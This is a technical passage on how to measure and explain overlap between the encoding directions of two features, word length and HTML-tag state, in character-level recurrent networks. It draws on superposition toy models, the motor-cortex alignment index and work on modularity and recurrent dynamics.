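Independent errors in the estimated directions u and v shrink the measured cosine towards 0, because they make both estimates longer without changing their dot product on average. To correct for this, a researcher can estimate each direction twice, on separate halves of the text. Let r_u be the cosine between the two estimates of u, and define r_v the same way for v. If the true cosine is c, the cosine between an estimate of u from one half and an estimate of v from the other is about c√(r_u r_v), so dividing it by √(r_u r_v) gives an estimate of c. For example, if r_u and r_v are both 0.5, a true cosine of 0.8 is measured as about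 0.4.

### Why a count may need several dimensions

So far, we have treated word length as having a single encoding direction. The most detailed evidence on how a language model counts characters, which comes from a transformer, suggests that this may be too simple. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

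A linear probe on an early layer explained 98.5% of the variance in this count, even though the model's activations for different counts do not lie along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Moving the activations from one count's average to another's within these six dimensions changed the model's line breaks.

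They give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is resolution. On a line, 150 counts must either stretch over a very wide range or sit so close together that noise blurs neighbouring values. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart without making any vector very long. Giving each count its own dimension would also keep them apart, but would use 150 dimensions.

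The second reason is that the model has to detect when the count is approaching the line width. With two or more dimensions, a weight matrix can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a line width slightly above it, which makes the dot product large just before the end of the line. If both numbers were represented in one dimension, a dot product could only multiply them, and the result would grow with the count without marking any particular distance from the end.

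When the states lie on a bent curve, no single direction encodes the count, because the state moves in different directions at different counts. The cosine between the average states for two counts is high when the counts are neighbours, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and reproduce it in a toy model by compressing many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions.

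A single cosine can miss overlap between two features, as a made-up example shows. Suppose word lengths from 0 to 12 are equally common and are evenly spaced along a half circle in the plane of two neurons' values, from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and that being inside a tag adds (0, 1). A straight line fitted to word length runs along the first axis, so its cosine with the tag direction is 0. Yet the second neuron has the value 1 both for a word length of 6 outside a tag and for a word length of 0 inside one. The tag direction lies entirely within the plane that word length uses, and 18% of the variance due to word length is along the tag direction.

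Nobody appears to have tested whether recurrent networks store word length along a curve. They may need less curvature for it, because words are much shorter than lines of text. Gurnee and colleagues found that two dimensions captured 92% of the variance for the number of characters remaining on a line, using values below 40. The argument from resolution still applies to a recurrent network whose neurons only take values between −1 and 1, since it cannot extend a count along a straight line indefinitely. The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in an LSTM tracked a count on its own, although other cells may also have carried parts of it.

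### Comparing subspaces

Principal angles extend the cosine to features that occupy several dimensions and so have to be compared as subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.

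In the half-circle example, the angle between the word-length plane and the tag direction is 0°, so this measure detects the overlap that the single cosine missed. However, its chance level is higher because larger subspaces contain more directions to compare. The largest cosine between two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space is typically about 0.35, whereas the cosine between two random single directions reaches 0.2 only about 2% of the time.

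Principal angles do not reflect how much a feature varies along each dimension. Suppose word length has a variance of 9 along one dimension and 1 along a second. Another count, the position in the line, has a variance of 9 along that second dimension and 1 along a third. The principal angles are 0° and 90°, which show that the two features share one dimension, but not that this dimension holds 10% of the variance for word length and 90% for position.

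Measures of shared variance take this into account. One of them, the alignment index, comes from Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*. They recorded neurons in two monkeys that first saw a target, then waited for a signal, then reached for it. For each of two periods, preparation and movement, they computed the ten principal components with the most variance. The index is

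A = Tr(D_moveᵀ C_prep D_move) / (σ_1 + … + σ_10)

C_prep is the covariance matrix of the activity during preparation, σ_1 to σ_10 are its ten largest singular values, and the columns of D_move are the ten movement components. The numerator is the preparatory variance that falls within the movement dimensions. The denominator is the most preparatory variance that any ten dimensions could capture. The index is 0 if the preparatory and movement dimensions are orthogonal and 1 if they coincide.

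With two components for each count in the made-up example, the index is 1/10 for the word-length variance within the position dimensions and 9/10 for the position variance within the word-length dimensions. Either figure alone can mislead, so a researcher should report both.

The index also depends on the number of components. In the half-circle example, the share of the tag-state variance that lies within the word-length dimensions is 0 with one component and 1 with two. Because the index measures variance, a low value does not rule out interference with a feature that causes little variance but strongly affects the output.

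In both monkeys, the index was close to zero. To test whether chance could explain this, Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of dimensions that followed the covariance of the recorded activity. These random sets had clearly higher indices, so the dimensions used in the two periods were closer to orthogonal than chance would predict. Four simulated models of motor cortex, two of them recurrent networks, also had higher indices than the monkeys. A later recurrent network model in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* reproduces an index far below the random level. The overlap was larger in a version of the model where all neurons participated to the same degree.

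For the running pair, the two periods could be text inside tags and text outside them. The index would then show whether the network counts letters in the same dimensions in both. To compare the features themselves, the researcher would replace C_prep with the covariance of the average hidden states for each word length, and D_move with the tag direction.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token in nearly orthogonal subspaces. This arrangement is useful because a flat boundary then separates the cases where the next word fits from those where it does not.

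### Counting shared neurons

A simpler approach is to list the k neurons that respond most strongly to each of two features and count how many appear on both lists. Two random sets of k neurons out of N share k²/N on average. For 20 neurons out of 128, this is about 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and fewer than 2% of random pairs share seven or more. Neurons that are very active in general tend to appear on both lists, so the expected overlap is higher in a real network.

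Two directions can share many neurons without overlapping. The earlier pair with shared neurons had a cosine of 0, and Elsayed and colleagues found a similar result in the monkeys. Few neurons were strongly active in only one period, so counting shared neurons would have greatly overstated the overlap between two nearly orthogonal subspaces.

Two features can have similar directions even when their lists of highest-weight neurons don't overlap. Suppose each feature has a weight of 1.5 on its own 20 neurons and a weight of 1 on the other 108. The two lists have no neuron in common, but the cosine is 0.97 because the 88 neurons on neither list contribute most of the dot product.

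### Information in single neurons

Mutual information captures any statistical relation between a neuron and a feature, including nonlinear ones that a linear weight misses, but correlated labels inflate it. Suppose half of all characters are inside tags, and a neuron records whether the current word is longer than three letters, which is true of 10% of characters inside tags and 90% of those outside. The neuron's mutual information with the tag state is then 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, even though it responds only to word length.

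Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, avoid this by using conditional mutual information. For a neuron z, a feature s_i and all the other features s_−i, it is

I(z; s_i | s_−i) = I(z; s) − I(z; s_−i)

where s stands for all the features together. This is the information that the neuron adds about one feature once the others are known. For the neuron in the example, it is 0 for tag state. Dividing by H(s_i | s_−i), the uncertainty about the feature that remains when the others are known, gives a value between 0 and 1.

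Dorrell and colleagues then combine these values into a score for the whole network. For each neuron, they divide the largest value by the sum of its values over all features. They average the results and rescale them so that the score is 1 when every neuron is informative about a single feature and 0 when every neuron is equally informative about all of them. Without noise, three of the two-neuron situations have these scores:

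| Situation | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated in the text only | 0 | 1 |
| Shared neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping directions | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The overlapping pair scores higher than the orthogonal pair with shared neurons because its second neuron responds only to tag state, whereas both neurons in the orthogonal pair respond to both features. The score is therefore useful for studying single neurons but measures overlap poorly.

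Conditioning also works only for features that the researcher has labelled. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report the positions of three objects relative to a moving agent. The objects' positions were correlated, but each neuron encoded only one object. When the analysis left out one object, the neurons that encoded it appeared to encode both of the others. In the running example, a neuron that tracks only the number of characters since a tag opened could likewise appear to encode both word length and tag state.

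A practical limit is that the estimates need plenty of data for every combination of features, and long words inside tags are rare.

### A procedure for word length and tag state

The following steps combine these measures for a character-level network and a text with HTML tags.

1. Record the hidden state at every letter, and label word length, tag state, the letter itself and other features that may vary with tags, such as the position in the line and the number of characters since the last angle bracket. Leave out spaces and punctuation, because a word length of 0 would otherwise stand for these characters as much as for a length.

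2. Count how often each word length occurs inside and outside tags. Drop the lengths that are rare in either place, and sample equal numbers from both for the rest.

3. Split the text into two halves by document. In each half, fit every neuron's activity jointly to the tag state, a separate coefficient for each word length, and the other labels. The tag coefficients of all the neurons form the tag direction, and the length coefficients form a curve.

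4. Estimate the tag direction again from short words only and from long words only. If the two differ by more than the estimation error, the simple sum of two features does not describe the network, and a single overlap figure would hide this.

5. Compute the principal components of the length curve. If one component has nearly all the variance, use the cosine between it and the tag direction. Otherwise, report the share of the tag direction's squared length that lies within the length subspace, and the share of the length variance that lies along the tag direction. Take the curve from one half of the text and the tag direction from the other, and use the agreement between halves to correct for estimation error.

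6. To obtain a chance level, shift the tag labels along the text by a large random number of characters and repeat the fit, a thousand times or so. Shifting keeps the runs of tag and non-tag characters intact but breaks their link to the hidden state. The resulting directions follow the covariance that remains after the fit has accounted for word length, so word length does not inflate the chance level.

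7. Repeat everything on several networks trained from different random starting points.

Choosing the labels in the first step takes some care. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with probes, and later realised they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the procedure finds a nearly straight length curve in a network with 128 units. Fitting each feature alone gives a cosine of 0.1 between the two directions, and fitting them jointly gives 0.6. Directions fitted on separate halves of the text have a cosine of 0.9 for word length and 0.8 for tag state, so the corrected estimate is 0.6/√(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.71. The measured 0.6 is far larger than random directions in 128 dimensions would usually give. But if 95% of the shifted labels give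 cosines between −0.55 and 0.55, it only just exceeds chance, and the researcher would want to see the same sign and a similar size in the other trained networks before treating the overlap as real. Finding out whether the overlap affects the network's predictions would take an intervention on the hidden state.

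## Why training data and limited width make features share directions

A cosine of 0.7 between the directions for word length and tag state would need an explanation, because a network with 128 units has plenty of room for two orthogonal directions. Researchers have studied three conditions that can make features share directions or neurons: the network has to store more features than it has dimensions, the features are correlated in the training data, or some combinations of their values never occur. The evidence comes mostly from small networks trained on artificial data. None of it concerns word length and tag state, so everything below about that pair is inference.

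### More features than dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues published what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration that a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their data were lists of numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so a higher S made the features sparser. The network compressed the list x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and then tried to rebuild it:

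x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the encoding direction along which the network reads one feature. Training minimized a squared error that weighted some features more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was 0 on 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Linear networks, which had no ReLU, never stored more features than they had dimensions.

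The ReLU removes negative interference, so two sparse features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, as in the earlier example. A negative bias b can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the true values too.

Shi and colleagues calculate when sharing one dimension is worthwhile for two independent features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. With opposite directions, the ReLU readout is wrong about both features whenever both are active, so its total squared error averages 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reporting 0 for the second gives an average error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when p is below 1/2. (If the network reports the second feature's average instead of 0, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.)

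When two features share one hidden value and each is active with probability p, the ReLU decoder leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is 11% at p = 0.1. A linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained, however sparse the features are, because half the variance of the hidden value comes from the other feature.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks dropped the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, sharing began with the less important features and reached the most important ones only when all features were very sparse. The toy models show that superposition can arise from training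 alone, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear which results would hold in real networks.

#### How much overlap a shortage of dimensions forces

A shortage of dimensions forces some encoding directions to overlap, but the overlaps can be small. One of the capacity results that Shi and colleagues review, the Welch bound, applies to any d directions in m dimensions, where d is larger than m. At least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of

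√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. For three directions in a plane, this is 0.5. For 1,280 directions in 128 dimensions, it is only 0.08, and even if the directions were random, the largest cosine among all the pairs would typically be about 0.4. Storing ten features per dimension therefore does not force any pair to have a cosine of 0.7. A network that uses only a few of its dimensions has less freedom.

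Small overlaps can add up when many features are active. If 20 other features each have the value 1 and all feature directions in a 128-dimensional hidden state are random, the typical interference in a readout along one direction is √(20/128), or about 0.4.

The number of features active at once thus matters more than the number stored. Garg and colleagues prove a version of this for a single linear decoder that must recover every combination of k active features to within a fixed error. The width it needs grows almost as fast as k², but only logarithmically with the number of features stored. With suitable encoding directions, a decoder that searches for a sparse set of features to explain the hidden state needs a width roughly proportional to k.

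Both results guarantee recovery for every combination of features, so a network that only has to do well on average may need less width. Neither result covers how a recurrent network reads its own state, which is through a linear map followed by a tanh or a gate. Shi and colleagues don't give a general width requirement for decoders of this kind.

Another measure, which Scherlis and colleagues call feature capacity, describes how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. For feature i it is

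|w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum runs over all encoding directions, including w_i. The capacity is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

If word length and tag state have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, and no other feature overlaps them, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61. Together they use 1.22 of the two dimensions they span. If the network were short of dimensions, we would expect other features to use some of the remaining 0.78. Finding no other features in that plane would therefore be evidence that limited width did not cause the overlap.

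Word length and tag state are poor candidates for this kind of sharing because neither is sparse. Word length is above zero at every letter, and the tag state may be 1 for half the characters in a text full of markup. Both are active at every letter of a tag name, and opposite directions fail when both features are active at once. They also affect a large share of the network's predictions, and in the toy models the most important features were the last to share directions.

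Scherlis and colleagues reach a consistent result in their simpler model with independent features, where sharing directions helps only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance.) A yes-or-no feature such as tag state meets this condition if it is on for less than about 21% or more than about 79% of characters. Tag state would therefore meet it in prose with an occasional tag, but not in a text that is half markup.

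### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features affect which ones share directions. They trained two-dimensional toy models on pairs of features that were always active together. With two pairs, the features within each pair got orthogonal directions. With three pairs, there was no room for this, so the features within each pair got adjacent directions. When the features were active on more than about a quarter of inputs, each pair merged into a single direction that stored only the sum of the two features. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions.

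Merging two features into one direction loses little if they are strongly positively correlated. Suppose two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ share one direction, and a linear readout estimates each of them as half their sum. The error for the first feature is (f₁ − f₂)/2, with variance (1 − ρ)/2. Half the variance is lost if the features are uncorrelated, but only 5% if the correlation is 0.9. If the features had opposite directions, the loss at a correlation of 0.9 would be 95%.

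Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, the estimate of feature i before the ReLU is

|w_i|² f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i

The sum in the middle is the interference from other features. If these features tend to be active when feature i is, positive dot products make the sum large when the estimate should also be large.

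#### The experiment with Wikipedia words

To test the idea with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the words occurred in each block as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They then trained an autoencoder of the same design as the toy models to compress each list into a much shorter vector and rebuild the list from it. The training set had about 1.6 million blocks and the test set 180,000.

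In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" lay near the matching months, so "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage named all the months, their contributions nearly cancelled, so the network did not wrongly reconstruct "Christmas". No two months had orthogonal directions, but a linear decoder still explained 98% of their variance.

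The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. But in 81% of the test blocks that contained it, interference from the other words brought the reconstruction closer to the correct value. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for similar passages that did not mention the band.

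Most words still depended on the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. Constructive interference therefore works alongside the filtering that Elhage and colleagues described.

#### When correlation leads to overlap

Correlated features can stop overlapping when a network has enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the encoding directions also formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were orthogonal and no longer reflected the correlations. In the Wikipedia networks, the months also became nearly orthogonal as the width grew, but the first ten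 Roman numerals were still arranged in order at a width where the months no longer overlapped.

Weight decay, which penalizes squared weights during training, can preserve the overlap in a wider network. Storing each feature along its own direction of length 1 adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, so storing 10,000 words this way would add 10,000. Storing only the 800 strongest patterns of correlation would add 800. This is consistent with the results from the Wikipedia networks, where clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but reappeared at 800 with weight decay.

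These results suggest that correlation affects which features overlap and with what sign, while limited width or weight decay determines whether the overlap survives training. The evidence comes mainly from autoencoders that read each feature along its own encoding direction, which a recurrent network need not do. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to output which words had appeared so far in a text, and it produced similar clusters and a circle of months. That task requires memory, but a transformer can attend to earlier words, so it does not have to carry everything in one vector.

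#### What this implies for the running pair

Word length and tag state may be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the text. Tags such as "em" contain short words, which makes the correlation negative. Web addresses and other long unbroken strings occur mostly inside tags, because HTML puts a link's address in the opening tag. If such strings make up much of the markup, the correlation is positive. Treating slashes and full stops as word boundaries would shorten these strings, but the file names and codes inside an address can still be long. If constructive interference causes the overlap, the cosine should have the same sign as the correlation.

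An overlap could also mean that the network hardly stores the tag state. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with less than 30% of their variance explained lay close to related words. Their networks had placed these words roughly according to the correlations without learning to reconstruct them well. Similarly, a tag direction close to the word-length direction might mean that the network mostly estimates the tag state from word length. If so, a probe for tag state should do little better than chance on a balanced sample.

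Features can also be related through the task. In another experiment by Prieto and colleagues, a network learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another. All pairs of cities occurred together equally often, yet a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from their vectors, explaining 98% of the variance. The vectors were arranged this way because the network had to compute directions between the cities.

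Word length and tag state both affect the chance that a space comes next. In ordinary text, a space becomes more likely as the word gets longer, but in the middle of a web address it is very unlikely. The network therefore has a reason to combine the two features, but it can do so without overlap. If it encodes word length along u = (1, 0) and tag state along v = (0, 1), the directions are orthogonal, and a readout along (1, −1) still gives a score for a space that rises with word length and falls inside a tag. The network also needs the tag state separately, for instance to predict a closing bracket.

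### Combinations that never occur

Dorrell and colleagues studied when it is better for a neuron to encode one feature than to mix several, so their theory concerns mixed neurons rather than overlapping directions. It describes a layer that must store the features exactly, using neurons whose activity cannot be negative, like firing rates in the brain or ReLU outputs. Training penalizes the squared weights and the average squared activity, which they treat as energy.

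#### Why mixing can save energy

The argument compares one neuron that mixes two features s₁ and s₂ with two neurons that keep them apart:

mixed: z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

separate: z₁ = w₁s₁ + b₁ and z₂ = w₂s₂ + b₂

Assume that both features have mean 0 and are uncorrelated. The average squared activity of the mixed neuron is then

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b²

where the angle brackets stand for averages over the data. The two separate neurons together cost

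w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂²

The first two terms are the same in both cases, so mixing saves energy when

b² < b₁² + b₂²

Each bias has to be just large enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. The mixed neuron's bias b therefore depends on the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ in the data.

Suppose both features range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, so the total penalty on the biases is 1² + 1² = 2. If the two features sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which has a penalty of 4, so separate neurons are better. If the sum of the features never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough, and its penalty is 1.44, so mixing is better. The penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

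Separate neurons are best only if the data, plotted with one feature against the other, fill enough of the square to enclose a circle of radius 1. The line on which the features add up to −1.2 passes 0.85 from the centre, so it cuts into the circle. If the features are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse because the penalty on a mixed neuron gains the term 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩. A negative correlation reduces this penalty when the two weights have the same sign.

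When the weights have opposite signs, the important corner of the square is instead the one where one feature is low and the other high. If the data include all four corners, separate neurons are best, however strongly the features are correlated. In the exact theory, the best solution depends on whether a combination occurs at all. In one dataset that Dorrell and colleagues constructed, removing a single point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones.

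This sensitivity to single points depends on the assumption that the network stores everything exactly. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this assumption by reducing the penalty for errors on a dataset of the four corners, one of which made up only 1% of the samples. The neurons became mixed, as if that corner were missing. A language model doesn't have to store everything exactly either, so very rare combinations may have little influence on it.

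#### Tests in feedforward networks

The theory is exact only for linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether nonlinear ones follow the same pattern. In one test, a network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received a 9-by-9 image with a single bright pixel. It had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, different neurons encoded region and position after training with the energy penalty. Without the penalty and the restriction to nonnegative activity, neurons encoded a mix of the two.

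Dorrell and colleagues then changed the combinations in the training data. Removing several combinations from one corner produced mixed neurons, but removing one did not. Removing combinations along the diagonals, even when this included one from each corner, had much less effect, as did repeating some combinations to make the two answers correlated. Comparisons at similar levels of statistical dependence gave the same pattern in an autoencoder for three artificial features and in a network trained on images of objects, so the missing corner mattered more than the strength of the dependence.

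#### Tests in recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, Dorrell and colleagues first used the task of producing two cosine waves at once. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, the two are never at their minimum together. The lowest value of cos t + cos 2t is −1.125, so the bias penalty is 1.27 for an equally weighted mixed neuron, compared with 2 for separate neurons. With frequencies in the ratio 3 to 2, the lowest value is −1.63 and the mixed neuron's penalty is 2.67, so separate neurons are better. Consistent with this, linear recurrent networks with 16 units mixed the waves when one frequency was a multiple of the other and separated them otherwise. ReLU networks did the same on a similar task that a linear network cannot solve.

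In a second experiment with less regular signals, Dorrell and colleagues used a two-unit tanh network as a teacher and chose its inputs to control which pairs of values its units took. They then trained 64-unit ReLU networks on the resulting sequences. Removing the corner combinations, in which both teacher units take extreme values, made the neurons more mixed. Making these combinations rarer had the same effect more slowly. When they stayed in the data, the neurons remained largely separate even though the teacher's two units were correlated.

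In a third experiment, a linear recurrent network had to track its position and its displacement from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms and was in one of two fixed places in others. The two kinds of information stayed in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards. This result agrees with two sets of animal recordings that had seemed to conflict. Cells that encode position mixed in information about reward only in the study where rewards stayed in fixed places throughout a day.

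#### From mixed neurons to overlapping directions

Neurons can respond to several features without the features' directions overlapping, and the penalty on weights discourages overlap. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for encoding directions of fixed length, the output weights are smallest when the directions are orthogonal. When directions overlap, the readout vector that isolates one feature from the others must be longer, which requires larger weights.

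Mixing might still cause some overlap. The dot product of two encoding directions is the sum, over all neurons, of the products of the two features' weights. If some neurons mix the features with weights of the same sign and others with weights of opposite signs, the products can cancel, as in the earlier example with shared neurons. If a single missing corner favours only one kind of neuron, the products may not cancel. The modularity scores in these experiments describe individual neurons, so they do not show whether mixing caused overlap.

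The theory also does not apply directly to the networks researchers have studied most closely on text. The hidden states of LSTMs and tanh networks can be negative, so their neurons need no bias to stay above zero, and standard training seldom penalizes activity. Researchers would have to add both a nonnegativity constraint and an activity penalty to meet the theory's conditions.

In a network that met these conditions, whether word length and tag state had separate or mixed neurons would depend on the longest words. A word length of 0 occurs both inside tags, at the opening bracket, and outside them, at every space. If the text contains only short tags such as "em", long words never occur inside tags, which favours mixed neurons. Web addresses add long strings inside tags, but if they are much longer than any ordinary word, the combination of greatest length and being outside a tag is missing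 instead. Separate neurons would be most likely in a text where the longest strings inside and outside tags are about equally long.

### Telling the causes apart

With artificial markup, a researcher could change one condition at a time, train several recurrent networks on each version and use joint regression to measure the overlap. The predictions below are inferences from the toy models. Those about missing combinations assume a ReLU network with the energy penalty.

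| Change | Limited width | Correlation | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hidden units | Overlap shrinks | Overlap shrinks, unless weight decay preserves it | Mixed neurons remain |
| Opposite correlation, with all combinations kept | No reason for the cosine to change sign | Cosine changes sign | Neurons stay separate |
| No long words inside tags, with the correlation kept as similar as possible | Little change | Little change | Mixed neurons appear |

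Adding hidden units should reduce the overlap whether it comes from correlation in the training data or from limited width, so the best way to tell the two causes apart is to reverse the correlation. A researcher could put long strings inside tags in one version of the text and short strings inside tags in the other, with a few of the opposite kind in each. If the cosine between the features' directions is positive for the first version and negative for the second, correlation is the likely cause. If the sign stays the same, or depends on the random starting weights, correlation is probably not the main cause.

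To test the effect of missing combinations, a researcher would count mixed neurons, because the theory predicts these and makes no prediction about the cosine. The researcher would remove the few remaining long words inside tags and adjust the other word lengths to keep the correlation similar. A clear rise in the number of mixed neurons would support the theory.

Some mixing may remain in a wide network even when the features are uncorrelated and every combination occurs, possibly by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, although the network had room for all of them. This mixing should vary between training runs. An overlap that keeps the same sign in every run would instead point to something the two features have in common, such as their effect on whether the next character is a space.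 To test that, the researcher could make spaces equally likely at every word length and in both tag states, and see whether the overlap disappears. The comparison would also have to account for memory, because a recurrent network has to preserve both features from one character to the next.

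## What memory and recurrence add

A recurrent network has to carry features such as word length and tag state from one character to the next, and this can change how much they overlap even though the weights stay fixed. Two features that are easy to tell apart at first may become nearly indistinguishable a few characters later. Memory also gives the hidden state more to hold, because a network that needs an input at a particular later time has to record when the input arrived as well as what it was.

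### How overlap changes between characters

Without the function f, a simple recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by W at each step and then adds the effect of the new character. If an opening bracket added the vector v to the hidden state and nothing has overwritten that vector in the s steps since, it has become W^s v. The recurrence therefore changes the direction that encodes the bracket as well as the value stored along it.

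Take the overlapping pair u = (1, 0) for word length and v = (0.8, 0.6) for tag state, with a made-up matrix

W = diag(1, 0.5)

The first neuron keeps its full value at each step, and the second keeps half of its value. The last two columns of the table give the noise variance of each isolating readout as a multiple of the variance in a single neuron.

| Steps later | Word-length direction | Tag direction | Cosine | Noise, word length | Noise, tag state |
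|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.94 | 8.1 | 11 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.15) | 0.98 | 29 | 44 |

Only the second neuron distinguishes the tag direction from the word-length direction, and its value halves at every step. The part the two directions share does not decay.

The first three characters of `<em>` show the effect. The bracket adds v and each letter adds u, so the hidden state goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.8, 0.3) to (2.8, 0.15). At each point, the state most easily confused with it is that of an ordinary word one letter longer, and the distance between the two shrinks from 0.63 to 0.36 to 0.25.

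Without noise, a readout could still recover both features after any number of steps, because W is invertible. Noise already in the second neuron does no extra harm, since it shrinks along with the tag signal. The figures in the table apply to noise that enters at readout, and noise from the intermediate steps would add to them.

A different matrix can reduce the overlap. With W = diag(0.5, 1), the shared part decays instead, and the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.55 to 0.32. The recurrence can also create overlap between orthogonal directions. Under diag(1, 0.5), the earlier pair with shared neurons, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, has a cosine of 0.6 after one step and 0.88 after two. Overlap in a trained network may therefore arise because the recurrence shrinks some directions faster than others, even if the features are uncorrelated in the text and the hidden state has enough dimensions to keep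 them separate.

An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves all lengths and angles, so the cosine would stay at 0.8 indefinitely. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004) showed in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that the length of the input history that linear networks of this kind can store grows with the number of neurons. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) links recency effects, where newer items are easier to retrieve than older ones, to recurrent weights that shrink the state and to neurons with a limited range. Although a rotation preserves the cosine, it changes the directions, so a probe fitted just after a bracket may fail a few characters later.

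#### When the network is nonlinear

In a tanh network, the change also depends on the current state. A small change in a neuron's input is multiplied by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − h² when the neuron's value is h. The slope is 1 at h = 0 but only about 0.1 at h = 0.95, so a neuron near 1 or −1 passes on little of the change. Because neurons' values differ between sentences, two features may overlap more in one sentence than in another.

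Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, derive the corresponding rule for networks that run in continuous time. If a_i is the change in the hidden state x per unit change in feature i, then

da_i/dt = (W φ′(x) − I) a_i + direct effect of the input

where φ′(x) contains the slopes of the activation function. The dot product of two such vectors, divided by their lengths, is the cosine between the features' encoding directions at that moment. In a network trained to use one kind of evidence and ignore another, depending on context, differences caused by the irrelevant evidence shrank over time.

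A researcher who pools characters at different distances from an opening bracket can measure a cosine for the running pair that is not correct at any of those distances. For example, if equal numbers of the sampled characters come zero, one and two steps after the bracket, the average tag vector is (0.8, 0.35), and its cosine with the word-length direction is 0.92, which does not match the cosine at any of the three steps. Including distance from the bracket as another label in a joint regression removes only the direct effect of distance. The researcher also has to let the tag direction vary with distance, for example by fitting it separately at each distance.

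### Resetting a feature in a shared unit

A network that tracks both word length and whether it is inside an HTML tag must reset the length to zero at every space but keep the tag state through the space in a tag such as `<a href="map.html">`. An LSTM's forget gate multiplies everything in a unit by the same number, so if the two features share a unit, the gate cannot erase one and keep the other.

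For simplicity, treat the two values as LSTM cells whose contents the network reads directly. Word length along u = (1, 0) uses only the first unit, and zeroing this unit changes the state as follows:

(L + 0.8T, 0.6T) → (0, 0.6T)

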